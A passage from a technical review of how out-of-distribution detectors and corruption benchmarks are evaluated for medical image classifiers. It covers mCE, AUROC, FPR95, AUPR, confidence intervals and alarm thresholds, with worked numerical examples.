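Each type has five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every image. The labels stay the same because the corruptions don't change what object is in the image. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to test how well a network performs on corruptions it was not trained on.

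Let E(s) be the classifier's error rate at severity s of one corruption. The corruption error (CE) compares it with the error rate A(s) of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

CE = [E(1) + … + E(5)] / [A(1) + … + A(5)]

Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. The average CE over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. A relative version first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images:

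Relative CE = [(E(1) − E(clean)) + … + (E(5) − E(clean))] / [(A(1) − A(clean)) + … + (A(5) − A(clean))]

Suppose AlexNet gets 40% of clean images wrong, and 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% at the five levels of fog. A newer network gets 20% of clean images wrong, and 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% in fog. Its corruption error (CE) is 250/350, or 71%. Its relative CE, which subtracts each network's clean error at every level, is 150/150, or 100%. Fog raises the error rate of both networks by the same amount, so the newer network's lower CE comes entirely from its lower error on clean images.

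The original scores showed much the same pattern. ResNet-50, a network from 2015, had an mCE of 76.7%, but the relative scores had barely changed since AlexNet. Later networks cope much better. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) applied the same 15 corruptions to small photographs in 100 categories. It measured the error rate among the images a system accepts, averaged over all possible thresholds. With the softmax score, this rate was 28.9% for a small conventional network and 6.9% for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

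ImageNet-C tests a classifier without a detector. A classifier with a low mean corruption error (mCE) may still be highly confident in every error it makes. If a detector sends a classifier's errors to a person, the classifier may do little harm even with a high mCE.

### Three ways to test a detector on corrupted images

An evaluator can count every corrupted image as OOD, as Lotfi and colleagues did with simulated head movement and noise, although it is debatable whether a slightly brightened scan is OOD. The evaluator can instead score the detector on whether it flags only the corrupted images that the classifier gets wrong. The evaluator can also plot the number of images flagged against corruption severity.

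Suppose an evaluator blurs 100 chest films at five levels and tests two detectors. One measures sharpness and flags any film less sharp than normal. The other flags films on which the classifier has low confidence, and in this example the classifier gets every flagged film wrong.

| Severity of blur | Classifier errors | Alarms, sharpness | Alarms, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 5 |
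| 1 | 6 | 100 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 100 | 8 |
| 3 | 15 | 100 | 14 |
| 4 | 30 | 100 | 27 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 45 |

If every blurred film counts as OOD, the sharpness detector is perfect and the confidence detector misses 80% of them. If only the classifier's errors count, the confidence detector catches 100 of the 109 errors on blurred films with no false alarms. The sharpness detector catches all 109 but also flags the 391 blurred films that the classifier reads correctly. As blur gets more severe, the confidence detector's alarms increase with the errors, while the sharpness detector's alarms reach 100 at the mildest blur and stay there.

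#### New classes and misread images

Real detectors can also change places when the test changes. Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava (2024), in *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?*, tested detectors on tumour types left out of training, and separately on whether they could pick out the corrupted images that the classifier got wrong. For the second test they used the prediction rejection ratio, which is 100% if every error gets a higher score than every correct answer and about 0% if the order is random. These are the results for one vision transformer trained on breast tissue:

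| Detector | AUROC, new tumour types | Rejection ratio, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.737 | 48.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.777 | 26.5% |
| ViM | 0.808 | 33.0% |

Oh and colleagues suggest that features matter most for recognising new classes, and that scores close to the classifier's output are better for finding its errors. This pattern did not hold for a different network on the same breast images, where the Mahalanobis distance also did better than softmax on the corrupted images (33.3% against 21.1%).

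#### Confidence and severity

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a classifier's confidence falls as corruption gets more severe. For each image and type of corruption, they compared the confidence at every pair of severities, including the clean image, and counted the pairs in which the more corrupted version got the higher confidence. If the confidence from clean to most severe is 95%, 96%, 90%, 92%, 80% and 70%, two of the 15 pairs are in the wrong order, or 13%. Random confidence would give 50% on average.

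The 13 networks they tested scored between 36% and 54%, which suggests that confidence was often a poor measure of damage. The printed formula divides by 10 pairs, although six levels make 15. If the scores were calculated this way, the true shares are a third lower. Networks whose accuracy held up better tended to have less orderly confidence.

This test assumes that confidence should fall each time the damage to an image increases. That is reasonable for blur that hides the shape of cells, but less reasonable for compression too mild for a pathologist to notice.

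### Medical versions

Snow and frost don't occur in mammograms, so medical researchers have replaced them with faults that arise when staff prepare, scan or store images. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) covers the widest range, with 12 public datasets and nine kinds of image. It simulates faults such as speckle noise in ultrasound, air bubbles on microscope slides, and the black corners that a dermatoscope (a magnifier for examining skin) leaves on a photograph. Zhang and colleagues simulate nine faults in pathology images, including pen marks on the slide.

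Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models with Corruption Emulation*, tried to model the physical causes of 21 faults in pathology images. They imitated bad staining by separating an image into its two dyes and changing the concentration of each. They used engineering software to simulate how a thin slice of tissue tears, and calculated blur from the wavelength of the light and the microscope's optics.

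*ROOD-MRI* (Boone, Biparva and colleagues, 2022) tests segmentation networks, which outline a structure instead of naming a disease, on MRI scans altered in 11 ways. The alterations include noise, changed contrast, lower resolution, movement and ghosting (faint copies of the head across the image). The paper measures accuracy with the Dice score, which is 1 when the outline matches the expert's exactly and 0 when the two don't overlap.

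| Benchmark | How the researchers set severity | Example of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| MedMNIST-C | Separately for each dataset, after reviewing earlier work | ResNet-50's balanced accuracy fell from 75.4% to 56.2%; a vision transformer's fell from 78.9% to 72.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Experts checked a sample of images | Error rates were 1.8 to 2.8 times those on clean images |
| Huang and colleagues | Senior pathologists confirmed the worst realistic level, with even steps below it | One network's Dice score fell from 0.78 to 0.39 on overexposed slides, but stayed at 0.78 with bubbles |
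| ROOD-MRI | The researchers' own visual judgement | Noise cut the average Dice score by 0.38 to 0.52, depending on the structure |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class, so a common class can't dominate it.

"Relative" robustness figures are not comparable between benchmarks. Di Salvo and colleagues subtract the error on clean images from the error on corrupted ones, as ImageNet-C does. Zhang and colleagues divide by the clean error instead, which can make a worse classifier look more robust. On lymph-node images, AlexNet misclassified 14.9% of clean images and 26.9% of corrupted ones, a ratio of 1.80. MobileNetV2 misclassified 9.7% and 26.6%, a ratio of 2.75, so it looks less robust even though it made fewer errors on both.

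Work from 2026 mostly reuses this approach. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) tests vision-language models on MediMeta-C, which applies seven corruptions at five severity levels to mammograms, chest X-rays, and images of blood cells and the retina. MediMeta-C's corruptions are more generic than those of MedMNIST-C. One is zoom blur, which occurs when a camera moves quickly towards its subject and so is unlikely in a mammogram. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) combines a corruption benchmark for brain tumours with a test of whether the network's uncertainty estimates are accurate.

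#### Severity changes the score

Nobody knows how often each level of damage occurs in hospitals. Boone and colleagues say they had to rely on their own experience because there are few measurements of how much scans vary between sites. Zhang and colleagues showed experts 135 corrupted images from each of two datasets. The experts thought 127 from one dataset and 130 from the other could plausibly occur in practice, but that doesn't show how common such images are.

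A detector's AUROC depends on the mix of severities in the test set. Suppose a detector separates blurred from clean films with AUROCs of 0.55, 0.65, 0.80, 0.95 and 1.00 at five severity levels, from mildest to most severe. With equal numbers of blurred films at each level, the overall AUROC is 0.79. ROOD-MRI gives each level two-thirds of the weight of the one before, to reflect the rarity of extreme cases. Those weights would give this detector an overall AUROC of 0.70. If 80% of a hospital's blurred films were at the mildest level, with 10%, 5%, 3% and 2% at the others, the overall AUROC would be 0.59.

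### Do results on artificial damage carry over to real changes?

#### Photographs

In the largest study of photographs, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks on artificially damaged images and on new collections of unaltered photographs. They found little connection between robustness to the two. Networks that are more accurate on ordinary images also tend to be more accurate on new collections, so the researchers measured "effective robustness", the accuracy beyond what a network's ordinary accuracy predicts. For example, if networks with 80% accuracy on the original test usually reach 68% on a new collection, one that reaches 70% has an effective robustness of 2 percentage points.

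Among networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness on corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a recreation of the ImageNet test set with new photographs. Either one therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Training on much larger and more varied datasets was the main thing that helped with real changes in the images, and it didn't always work.

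This result may not apply directly to hospitals. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs, so resistance to noise and blur may have little effect on accuracy there, but a new scanner often changes noise, sharpness and contrast. Taori and colleagues also tested networks on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Networks trained with a combination of two methods for altering images were 11.2 percentage points more accurate than expected on that test.

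*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reports that some selections of corruptions predict robustness to real changes much better than others. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) points out that corruptions can overlap, meaning that networks that resist one also tend to resist the other. A benchmark with several overlapping corruptions in effect counts the same ability more than once. For chest X-rays, four of the 13 corruptions in MedMNIST-C are types of noise.

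#### Medical images

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct medical comparison. They tested whether a network's error rate on clean or corrupted images could predict its error rate on cervical cell images from more than six hospitals that had supplied no training images. Error rates on clean images from the original hospitals were almost uncorrelated with error rates at the new hospitals (−0.02), while error rates on corrupted images had a correlation of 0.45.

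This correlation explains only about a fifth of the variation. With only 30 data points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.1 to 0.7. The uncertainty is greater if several points come from repeated training of the same kind of network, which is probably the case.

Another way to test the connection is to train a network on artificial faults and see whether this improves its performance at a new hospital. Huang and colleagues trained a network to find breast cancer in lymph-node images from three hospitals, then tested it on images from two others. The table includes AugMix, a standard method that mixes generic corruptions into the training images.

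| Training images | Accuracy, hospital 4 | Accuracy, hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No added corruptions | 75.3% | 57.2% |
| AugMix | 86.6% | 76.9% |
| Random changes of stain | 88.0% | 91.6% |
| AugMix with the 21 pathology faults | 94.9% | 92.2% |

Artificial faults helped here, and realistic ones helped more than generic ones. But at hospital 5, random stain changes did almost as well as the full set of faults, so imitating torn tissue and bubbles added little there. The result for hospital 4 may slightly overstate performance because its images served as the validation set, which developers normally use to choose between versions of a network.

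The difference from Taori and colleagues' findings makes sense if much of the variation between these hospitals is in the stain, which software can imitate well. Tissue contrast may play a similar role in MRI. *The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data* found that a network did well on scans made with similar protocols, but substantially worse on groups of patients whose scans had visibly different tissue contrast. Training on a wider range of real scanners and protocols improved its performance.

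#### Detectors

These studies concern classifier accuracy, and there is less evidence on whether detector rankings carry over from photographs to medical images. Jaeger and colleagues' results are mixed. The ranking carried over in one comparison using a vision transformer, where the softmax score led to fewer accepted errors than the Mahalanobis distance on both corrupted photographs (6.9% against 8.3%) and lymph-node images from a new hospital (6.3% against 9.5%).

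With a conventional network, the method that did best on the corrupted photographs did badly at the new hospital. It combined a training method called Deep Gamblers with Monte Carlo dropout and a softmax score. Its rate of accepted errors on the corrupted photographs was 26.8%, slightly better than the 28.9% for softmax alone. At the new hospital, its rate was 27.3%, compared with 14.3% for softmax alone. The comparison is rough, because one test used photographs and the other used tissue images, and the hospital results varied greatly between training runs. Still, it is a reason not to choose a detector for a hospital based on how it performs on corrupted photographs.

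### Strengths and limits of artificial damage

The best argument for corruption tests is that each damaged image has an undamaged version showing the same patient and disease, so any change in score comes from the damage. Boone and colleagues, for instance, found that compressing contrast cut the Dice score by 0.22 for white matter lesions but by only 0.02 for the brain's ventricles. They attribute the difference to the compression reducing contrast in bright parts of the scan, since the lesions are bright and the ventricles are dark. Scans collected from several hospitals would rarely allow such a specific explanation. Evaluators can also produce faults that are too rare to collect.

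Testing a network on increasingly corrupted images can show where it starts to fail without warning. In one of Boone and colleagues' examples, a trained person could still outline the lesions at the highest level of noise, but beyond the second level the network found none on the same slice, so its output would look to a user like a healthy scan.

The known labels are also useful, but severe damage can erase the finding that a label describes. Experts in Zhang and colleagues' study correctly recognised 118 of the 135 corrupted lymph-node images. A classifier might be unable to avoid errors on the other 17, and the right response would be to reject those images.

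Most benchmarks apply one fault at a time, but a new scanner may change contrast, noise and resolution together. *MID* (2026), which tests a way to monitor segmentation quality, adds ghosting, noise and movement to one type of prostate MRI. It leaves the accompanying diffusion images clean, although a patient who moves could easily degrade both.

Corruptions also leave the patients and the mix of diseases unchanged. Blurring or darkening the films used to test Zech and colleagues' pneumonia classifier would not have changed the very different pneumonia rates at its two hospital systems, so a corruption test could have missed that problem.

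Training on corruptions similar to those in the test can inflate the results. When Di Salvo and colleagues trained a network on the corruptions in their benchmark, its average AUROC on corrupted images rose by 9.2 percentage points. When they trained on some families of corruption and tested on others, the gain was 4.0 points, about the same as the 3.9 from a generic method. More than half of the original gain therefore came from training on the same families of corruption that were in the test.

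Such training also affects what a detector should flag. If a classifier was trained on thousands of blurred films, a new blurred film resembles its training images, so a detector may not need to flag it.

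## What AUROC measures and what it leaves out

AUROC is a good measure of how well a detector ranks out-of-distribution (OOD) images above familiar ones, whether the OOD images come from another hospital or were blurred by software. A hospital also needs to know how many OOD images the detector would miss, how many false alarms its radiologists would have to review, and whether the detector consistently misses a particular kind of image. Two detectors with the same AUROC of 0.95 can differ widely on all three.

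### From the curve to a probability

For a threshold t, let D(t) be the detection rate and F(t) the false-alarm rate. The ROC curve plots D against F as t falls from the highest score to the lowest.

Each time t passes the score of one of the n ID images, F rises by 1/n and the curve moves a step to the right. The area under that step is a strip of width 1/n and height D(t), and D(t) is the share of OOD images that outscore this particular ID image. Adding up the strips gives

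AUROC = average over ID images of (share of OOD images with a higher score)

AUROC is the chance that a random OOD image scores higher than a random ID image, with ties counting as half. Among the ten invented films from earlier, the share of OOD films scoring above each of the five ID films was 40%, 60%, 80%, 80% and 100%. The AUROC is the average of these shares, 0.72.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, use an equivalent formula that starts from the OOD images:

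AUROC = 1 − average over OOD images of F(that image's score)

If the hospital set its threshold at the score of each OOD film in turn, the false-alarm rates would be 0%, 0%, 20%, 40% and 80%. Their average is 28%, so the AUROC is again 1 − 0.28 = 0.72.

### What an AUROC of 0.95 looks like in use

Suppose a detector's scores for ID images follow a bell curve with a mean of 0, and its scores for OOD images follow one with a mean of 2.326. Both have a standard deviation of 1. The difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score then has a mean of 2.326 and a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = 1.414, so

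AUROC = Φ(2.326 / 1.414) = Φ(1.645) = 0.95

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Now suppose that 100 of a hospital's next 10,000 images are OOD.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | OOD images caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 ID images | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.326 | 1% | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| 1.645 | 5% | 75 | 495 | 13% |
| 0.681 | 25% | 95 | about 2,450 | 4% |

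The AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it is 0.95 whichever one the hospital picks. Most of that average comes from thresholds no hospital would use. Thresholds with false-alarm rates of 5% or less contribute only 0.03 of the 0.95.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how common OOD images are. If half of the 10,000 images were OOD, AUROC would still be 0.95, but 94% of the alarms at the 5% false-alarm rate would be right. The mix of images in benchmarks is often closer to this than to the mix in a hospital. In OpenMIBOOD, Gutbrod and colleagues report that the average set of shifted or OOD images is 3 to 59 times as large as the set of ID test images, depending on the benchmark, and note that ID images are more common in clinical use.

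AUROC also doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, only on their order. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often choose more extensive surgery when this probability is at least 10%. If a programming error divided every probability by 100, no woman would reach that threshold, but the AUROC would be the same.

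The distance between an OOD detector's scores for ID and OOD images matters because someone has to set a threshold between them. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, simulated detectors with perfect AUROCs. One gave ID and OOD images widely separated scores, while another gave them scores so close that a slight error in the threshold would cause many misses or false alarms. The paper proposes an additional measure, based on how error rates change with the threshold, to distinguish such detectors.

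### The case for AUROC

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which helps researchers compare detectors. Energy scores can be negative and softmax scores lie between 0 and 1, so the two have no common threshold, but researchers can still compare how well they rank the same images. Hendrycks and Gimpel adopted AUROC partly because it avoids choosing a threshold. A developer who publishes a detector doesn't know how many alarms each hospital can handle, or how much harm a miss would do there.

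AUROC is also useful because it does not depend on the share of OOD images in the benchmark. The same detector can have the same AUROC, apart from sampling error, on a benchmark with 60 OOD images for every ID image and on one with equal numbers of each. AUROC also stays the same whether the researcher treats ID or OOD images as the "positive" class, as long as the direction of the scores is reversed to match. Several alternative metrics have neither property.

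Van Calster and colleagues argue that AUROC is a clear measure of one thing, the separation between two groups, and they reject the common complaint that it is misleading when the condition to be detected is rare. They also say that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful, because usefulness depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Their guidance concerns models that predict disease, but both points apply to OOD detectors.

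### A detector with the same AUROC and a blind spot

Imagine another detector that gives 90% of OOD images higher scores than any ID image. On the remaining 10% it does no better than chance. Its AUROC is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

which is the same as for the detector with two bell curves. At a 5% false-alarm rate, this blind-spot detector catches all 90 of the easy OOD images and, on average, half an image from the other ten. In total it catches about 90 of the 100, while the bell-curve detector catches 75. Most people would choose the blind-spot detector on those figures.

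But suppose the 90 easy images are knees and lateral views, and the other ten are chest films that are ordinary except for a pneumothorax. The blind-spot detector misses nearly every pneumothorax. The bell-curve detector catches seven or eight of the ten, if it scores pneumothorax films like other OOD images. To catch nine of the ten, the blind-spot detector would need a threshold so low that it also flags 90% of ID images.

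An average over several OOD datasets can hide a failure on one of them in the same way. A detector with an AUROC of 1.00 on nine datasets and 0.50 on the tenth has an average of 0.95. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report a real case in which the ID images were small everyday photographs and the detector, ODIN, used one threshold that accepted 95% of them.

| OOD images | AUROC | Share of OOD images missed |
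|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (objects and animals) | 0.991 | 4.3% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.979 | 11.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.899 | 50.9% |

The average AUROC is 0.956, but the detector missed half of the house numbers. Averages can also hide weak results outside image classification. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested detectors on a program that lands a simulated spacecraft, with nine kinds of fault added. The detector with the best average AUROC, 0.874, scored 0.636 on a fault that changed the craft's movement only when it fired its main engine.

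A table with a row for each kind of OOD image would reveal such a blind spot if the test includes that kind. A kind that makes up 1% of a hospital's OOD images has about a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100 of them.

### How certain is the figure?

An AUROC from a test set estimates what the detector would achieve on all similar images. Researchers often use the bootstrap to measure the uncertainty of this estimate. For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues randomly drew 894 women from their dataset of 894, allowing repeats, and recalculated the AUROC. They did this 1,000 times and took the range of the middle 95% of results as the confidence interval. The AUROC was 0.91, with a confidence interval of 0.89 to 0.93.

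OOD test sets are often small. With 100 ID and 100 OOD images from different patients, the confidence interval around an AUROC of 0.95 runs from about 0.92 to 0.98. Detectors at the two ends of this interval would perform very differently in use. If the ID and OOD scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.92 corresponds to detecting 63% of OOD images at a 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.98 corresponds to detecting 90%.

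When two detectors score the same images, the evaluator should draw the same bootstrap samples for both and calculate a confidence interval for the difference between their AUROCs. Some images are hard for both detectors, so their AUROCs tend to rise and fall together across samples. The interval for the difference can therefore exclude zero even when the two separate intervals overlap.

#### Several images from one patient

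When a test set contains several images of each patient, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent images:

effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of images, m is the number per patient, and ρ is the correlation between results for images of the same patient. With 100 OOD images from ten patients and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of images is 100/5.5, or about 18. If the detector catches 75 of the 100 images, the interval for its detection rate runs from about 66% to 83% when calculated as if the images were independent. With 18 effective images, it runs from about 52% to 89%.

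The bootstrap can allow for this by drawing whole patients instead of single images. Mittag and colleagues similarly draw complete simulated landings instead of single moments. But the method needs a reasonable number of patients. All 427 clear test frames in OpenMIBOOD's surgery benchmark come from one operation, so those frames cannot show how much the false-alarm rate varies between operations.

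A confidence interval also applies only to patients like those in the test. *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, Statistics Views' lay summary of a 2025 statistical paper, recommends testing prediction models on independent data, for example from hospitals in other countries, to see how performance varies.

#### When a test finds no misses

If a detector catches all 100 OOD images in a test, its true miss rate may still be above zero. With a true miss rate p, the chance of seeing no misses among n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

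p = 3/n

If a detector misses none of 100 OOD images, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, with 95% confidence (the rule of three). To show that the miss rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs about 300 OOD images from different patients with no misses. If one in 100 routine hospital images is OOD, the evaluator would have to collect around 30,000 to find that many.

The rule assumes that the OOD images in the test are a random sample of those the hospital will receive. If a detector flags all 300 knee films in a test, the result does not show how often it will miss pneumothorax.

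### What the other measures add

Researchers often report other metrics alongside AUROC. Here are the main ones for the two invented detectors, assuming that 1% of images are OOD for metrics that depend on that percentage.

| Measure | Bell-curve detector | Blind-spot detector |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| OOD images let through when 95% of ID images are accepted | 25% | 9.5% |
| ID images flagged when 95% of OOD images are caught | 25% | 50% |
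| AUPR-out | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| AUPR-in | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Average detection rate at false-alarm rates up to 5% | 60% | 90% |
| Share of alarms that are right, at a 5% false-alarm rate | 13% | 15% |

#### FPR95

The second and third rows are both called FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, because researchers disagree about which class is positive. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) treats ID images as positive, so its false positives are OOD images that the detector accepts as ID. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) treats OOD images as positive, so its false positives are ID images that the detector flags as OOD.

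The choice of definition reverses the ranking of the invented detectors. Lower is better under both definitions, but the blind-spot detector scores 9.5% against 25% under one and 50% against 25% under the other. A reader who assumes the wrong definition would therefore choose the less suitable detector.

Some papers mix up the two meanings. In their survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) define FPR95 as the share of OOD images accepted as ID, but then describe it as a measure of false alarms, although those images are misses. OpenMIBOOD has a similar mismatch between its stated definition and its published figures.

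Either version adds the most obvious thing AUROC leaves out, which is how the detector performs at a single threshold. The version that accepts 95% of ID images is more realistic, because a developer can set that threshold without any OOD images. The version that catches 95% of OOD images needs a different threshold for each OOD dataset, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out, while a hospital has to use one threshold for everything. The 95% figure is also only a convention, and a 5% false-alarm rate may be far too high for a hospital where only one image in 1,000 is OOD.

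#### Area under the precision-recall curve

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is another name for the detection rate. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) is the average precision as recall rises from 0% to 100%. AUPR-out treats OOD images as the positive class and AUPR-in treats ID images as positive.

Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on how common OOD images are. The AUPR-out of the bell-curve detector is 0.95 if half the images are OOD and 0.40 if 1% are. Hendrycks and Gimpel recommended AUPR partly for this reason. This dependence helps only if the test set has the same share of OOD images as the hospital, but researchers generally choose that share for convenience. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, for example, used one OOD image for every five ID images.

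In an extreme example from OpenMIBOOD, a detector called RankFeat had an AUROC of 0.516 on one of the new tumour types, barely better than guessing. Its AUPR-out was 0.983 because OOD images outnumbered ID images by more than 50 to one, so almost any image it flagged would have been OOD. Its AUPR-in was 0.017. Gutbrod and colleagues combine the two AUPR values in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low but still depends on the ratio of OOD to ID images in the test set.

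McDermott and colleagues object to the widespread belief that AUPR is simply the better measure when one class is rare. They found 424 papers that made this claim, 167 of them without citing any source. They also proved a formula for AUPR-out, where π is the share of images that are OOD:

AUPR-out = 1 − (1 − π) × average over OOD images of [F(t) / share of all images flagged at t]

As in the AUROC formula, t is the score of each OOD image in turn. The only new part that depends on the detector is the division by the share of images it flags. This division gives more weight to high thresholds, where that share is small.

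For the ten films, AUPR-out, calculated as the mean of the precision at each OOD film, is 0.794. The child's film ranks just below the ID film with a pacemaker, and the pneumothorax film ranks just below an ordinary ID film. Swapping either pair raises the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.76, but AUPR-out rises to 0.844 if the child's film moves up and only to 0.808 if the pneumothorax film does. A developer who tunes a detector by AUPR-out therefore has more reason to move up OOD images that already score high than those near the bottom.

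The same weighting can favour one group of patients over another. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, one with 5% positive cases and the other with 1%, and repeatedly made whichever change to the scores most improved the overall AUROC or AUPR. Optimising AUROC improved the ranking in both groups. Optimising AUPR mainly improved the ranking in the group with more positives, and in one version of the experiment it made the ranking in the other group worse.

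They recommend AUROC when misses are harmful, as in cancer screening, and AUPR when false positives are costly and fairness between groups isn't a concern, as in choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests. OOD detection doesn't fit either case well. A miss can be harmful, which favours AUROC. But their argument assumes that a user who fears misses will set a low threshold, and with 99 ID images for every OOD image, a low threshold would give radiologists too many false alarms. The hospital therefore has to use high thresholds, and AUROC gives little weight to those.

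#### Partial AUROC

Partial AUROC measures the area under only the part of the curve that hospitals would use, for example false-alarm rates up to 5%. Dividing this area by 0.05 gives the average detection rate over that range, which is 60% for the bell-curve detector and 90% for the blind-spot detector.

Van Calster and colleagues advise against it, arguing that a fixed minimum for sensitivity or specificity has no basis in decision theory because the right trade-off depends on how common the condition is and how much harm each kind of error does. The objection is weaker when the limit comes from staff time. If radiologists have time for 500 extra films in every 10,000, the hospital can't go much above a 5% false-alarm rate. But the hospital would probably run the detector near that limit, so the detection rate there (75% for the bell-curve detector) is more useful than an average over all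 the stricter thresholds.

#### Predictive value

The share of alarms that are right is also called the positive predictive value. With detection rate D, false-alarm rate F and OOD share π, it is

predictive value = πD / [πD + (1 − π)F]

At a 5% false-alarm rate, 63% of the images the bell-curve detector flags are OOD if one image in ten is OOD, 13% if one in 100 is, and 1.5% if one in 1,000 is. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, warns that predictive values change between groups of patients because prevalence differs.

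Predictive value can depend heavily on how common the disease is. At the 10% threshold, the ADNEX model classified 578 of the 894 women as high risk, and 414 of these had a malignant tumour, a predictive value of 72%. But 49% of the women in the study had cancer. In a group where 1% had cancer, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a predictive value under 3%.

Radiologists experience the predictive value directly, because it determines what share of the flagged films turn out to be ordinary. A hospital can measure it without knowing how common OOD images are, by recording what its radiologists find when they check the alarms. But a detector that flags only the most obvious knee films could have a predictive value of 100% and miss every other OOD image. Misses are harder to find, because someone has to check a random sample of the images that the detector let through.

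### What medical guidance recommends

In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025), Van Calster and colleagues compared 32 performance measures. They recommend that researchers report AUROC together with a plot showing whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, a measure of clinical usefulness, and a plot of the predictions for patients with and without the condition.

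The last of these is easy to apply to OOD detection. A plot of the scores for ID images and for each kind of OOD image would show that the blind-spot detector gives pneumothorax films the same scores as ordinary films. Comparing probabilities with frequencies is less relevant, because most OOD scores aren't meant to be probabilities.

Experts disagree about the F1 score. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a guideline for orthopaedic research, calls it particularly important when one class is much larger than the other. Van Calster and colleagues warn against it because, of the 32 measures they assessed, only F1 fails both of their tests. A model can raise its F1 score by giving wrong probabilities, and the score mixes accuracy with usefulness without properly accounting for the consequences of errors.

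To measure usefulness they recommend net benefit, which subtracts a penalty for false positives from the number of true positives. An evaluator can adapt it to an OOD detector by choosing w, the harm of a false alarm as a fraction of the benefit of catching an OOD image:

net benefit = (OOD images caught − w × false alarms) / all images

Suppose a hospital would accept up to nine false alarms to catch one OOD image, so w is 1/9. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the bell-curve detector's net benefit per 10,000 images is 50 − 99/9 = 39, equivalent to catching 39 OOD images with no false alarms. At a 5% rate, it is 75 − 495/9 = 20. If the hospital would accept up to 50 false alarms per OOD image caught, the net benefits are 48 and 65, and the 5% rate is better.

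The formula gives equal weight to every OOD image, so the blind-spot detector still scores higher than the bell-curve detector. To give a missed pneumothorax more weight than a missed knee image, an evaluator needs a separate detection rate for each. The evaluator could also count only the images that the classifier gets wrong, as risk-coverage measures do.

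## Setting the alarm threshold and keeping it valid elsewhere

A detector can't flag anything until someone sets a threshold. Developers can set it at a percentile of the scores of ID images, tune it on a sample of OOD images, or weigh the harm of missing an image against the work of reviewing one. They can also use a conformal method, which comes with a statistical guarantee on false alarms. A threshold that works well on images like those used to set it may flag most of the ordinary images at another hospital, or hardly any images.

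### From a percentile to a cost

The simplest method needs only ID images. The developer runs the detector on 1,000 of them, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and puts the threshold just above the 950th, so that the detector flags the top 50. These images should not come from the training set, because training images often get lower scores than new images of the same kind. A threshold set on training images would then be too low and cause extra false alarms.

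This method fixes the false-alarm rate without considering what errors cost. A hospital that can put a price on each kind of error can instead look for the threshold with the lowest expected cost:

cost per image = OOD share × miss rate × cost of a miss + ID share × false-alarm rate × cost of a review

The table shows the burden of errors per 10,000 images, measured in reviews, if 1% are OOD. It uses the bell-curve detector from the previous section, whose ID and OOD scores have means of 0 and 2.326.

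| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Cost if a miss equals 20 reviews | Cost if a miss equals 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 50% | 1,100 | 5,100 |
| 1.85 | 3% | 68% | 950 | 3,490 |
| 1.65 | 5% | 75% | 990 | 2,970 |
| 1.16 | 12% | 88% | 1,460 | 2,440 |

If a miss costs as much as 20 reviews, the best threshold gives about 3% false alarms and 68% detection. If it costs as much as 100, the best point is about 12% and 88%. For this detector, the best threshold is

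t = 2.326/2 + ln(99/C) / 2.326

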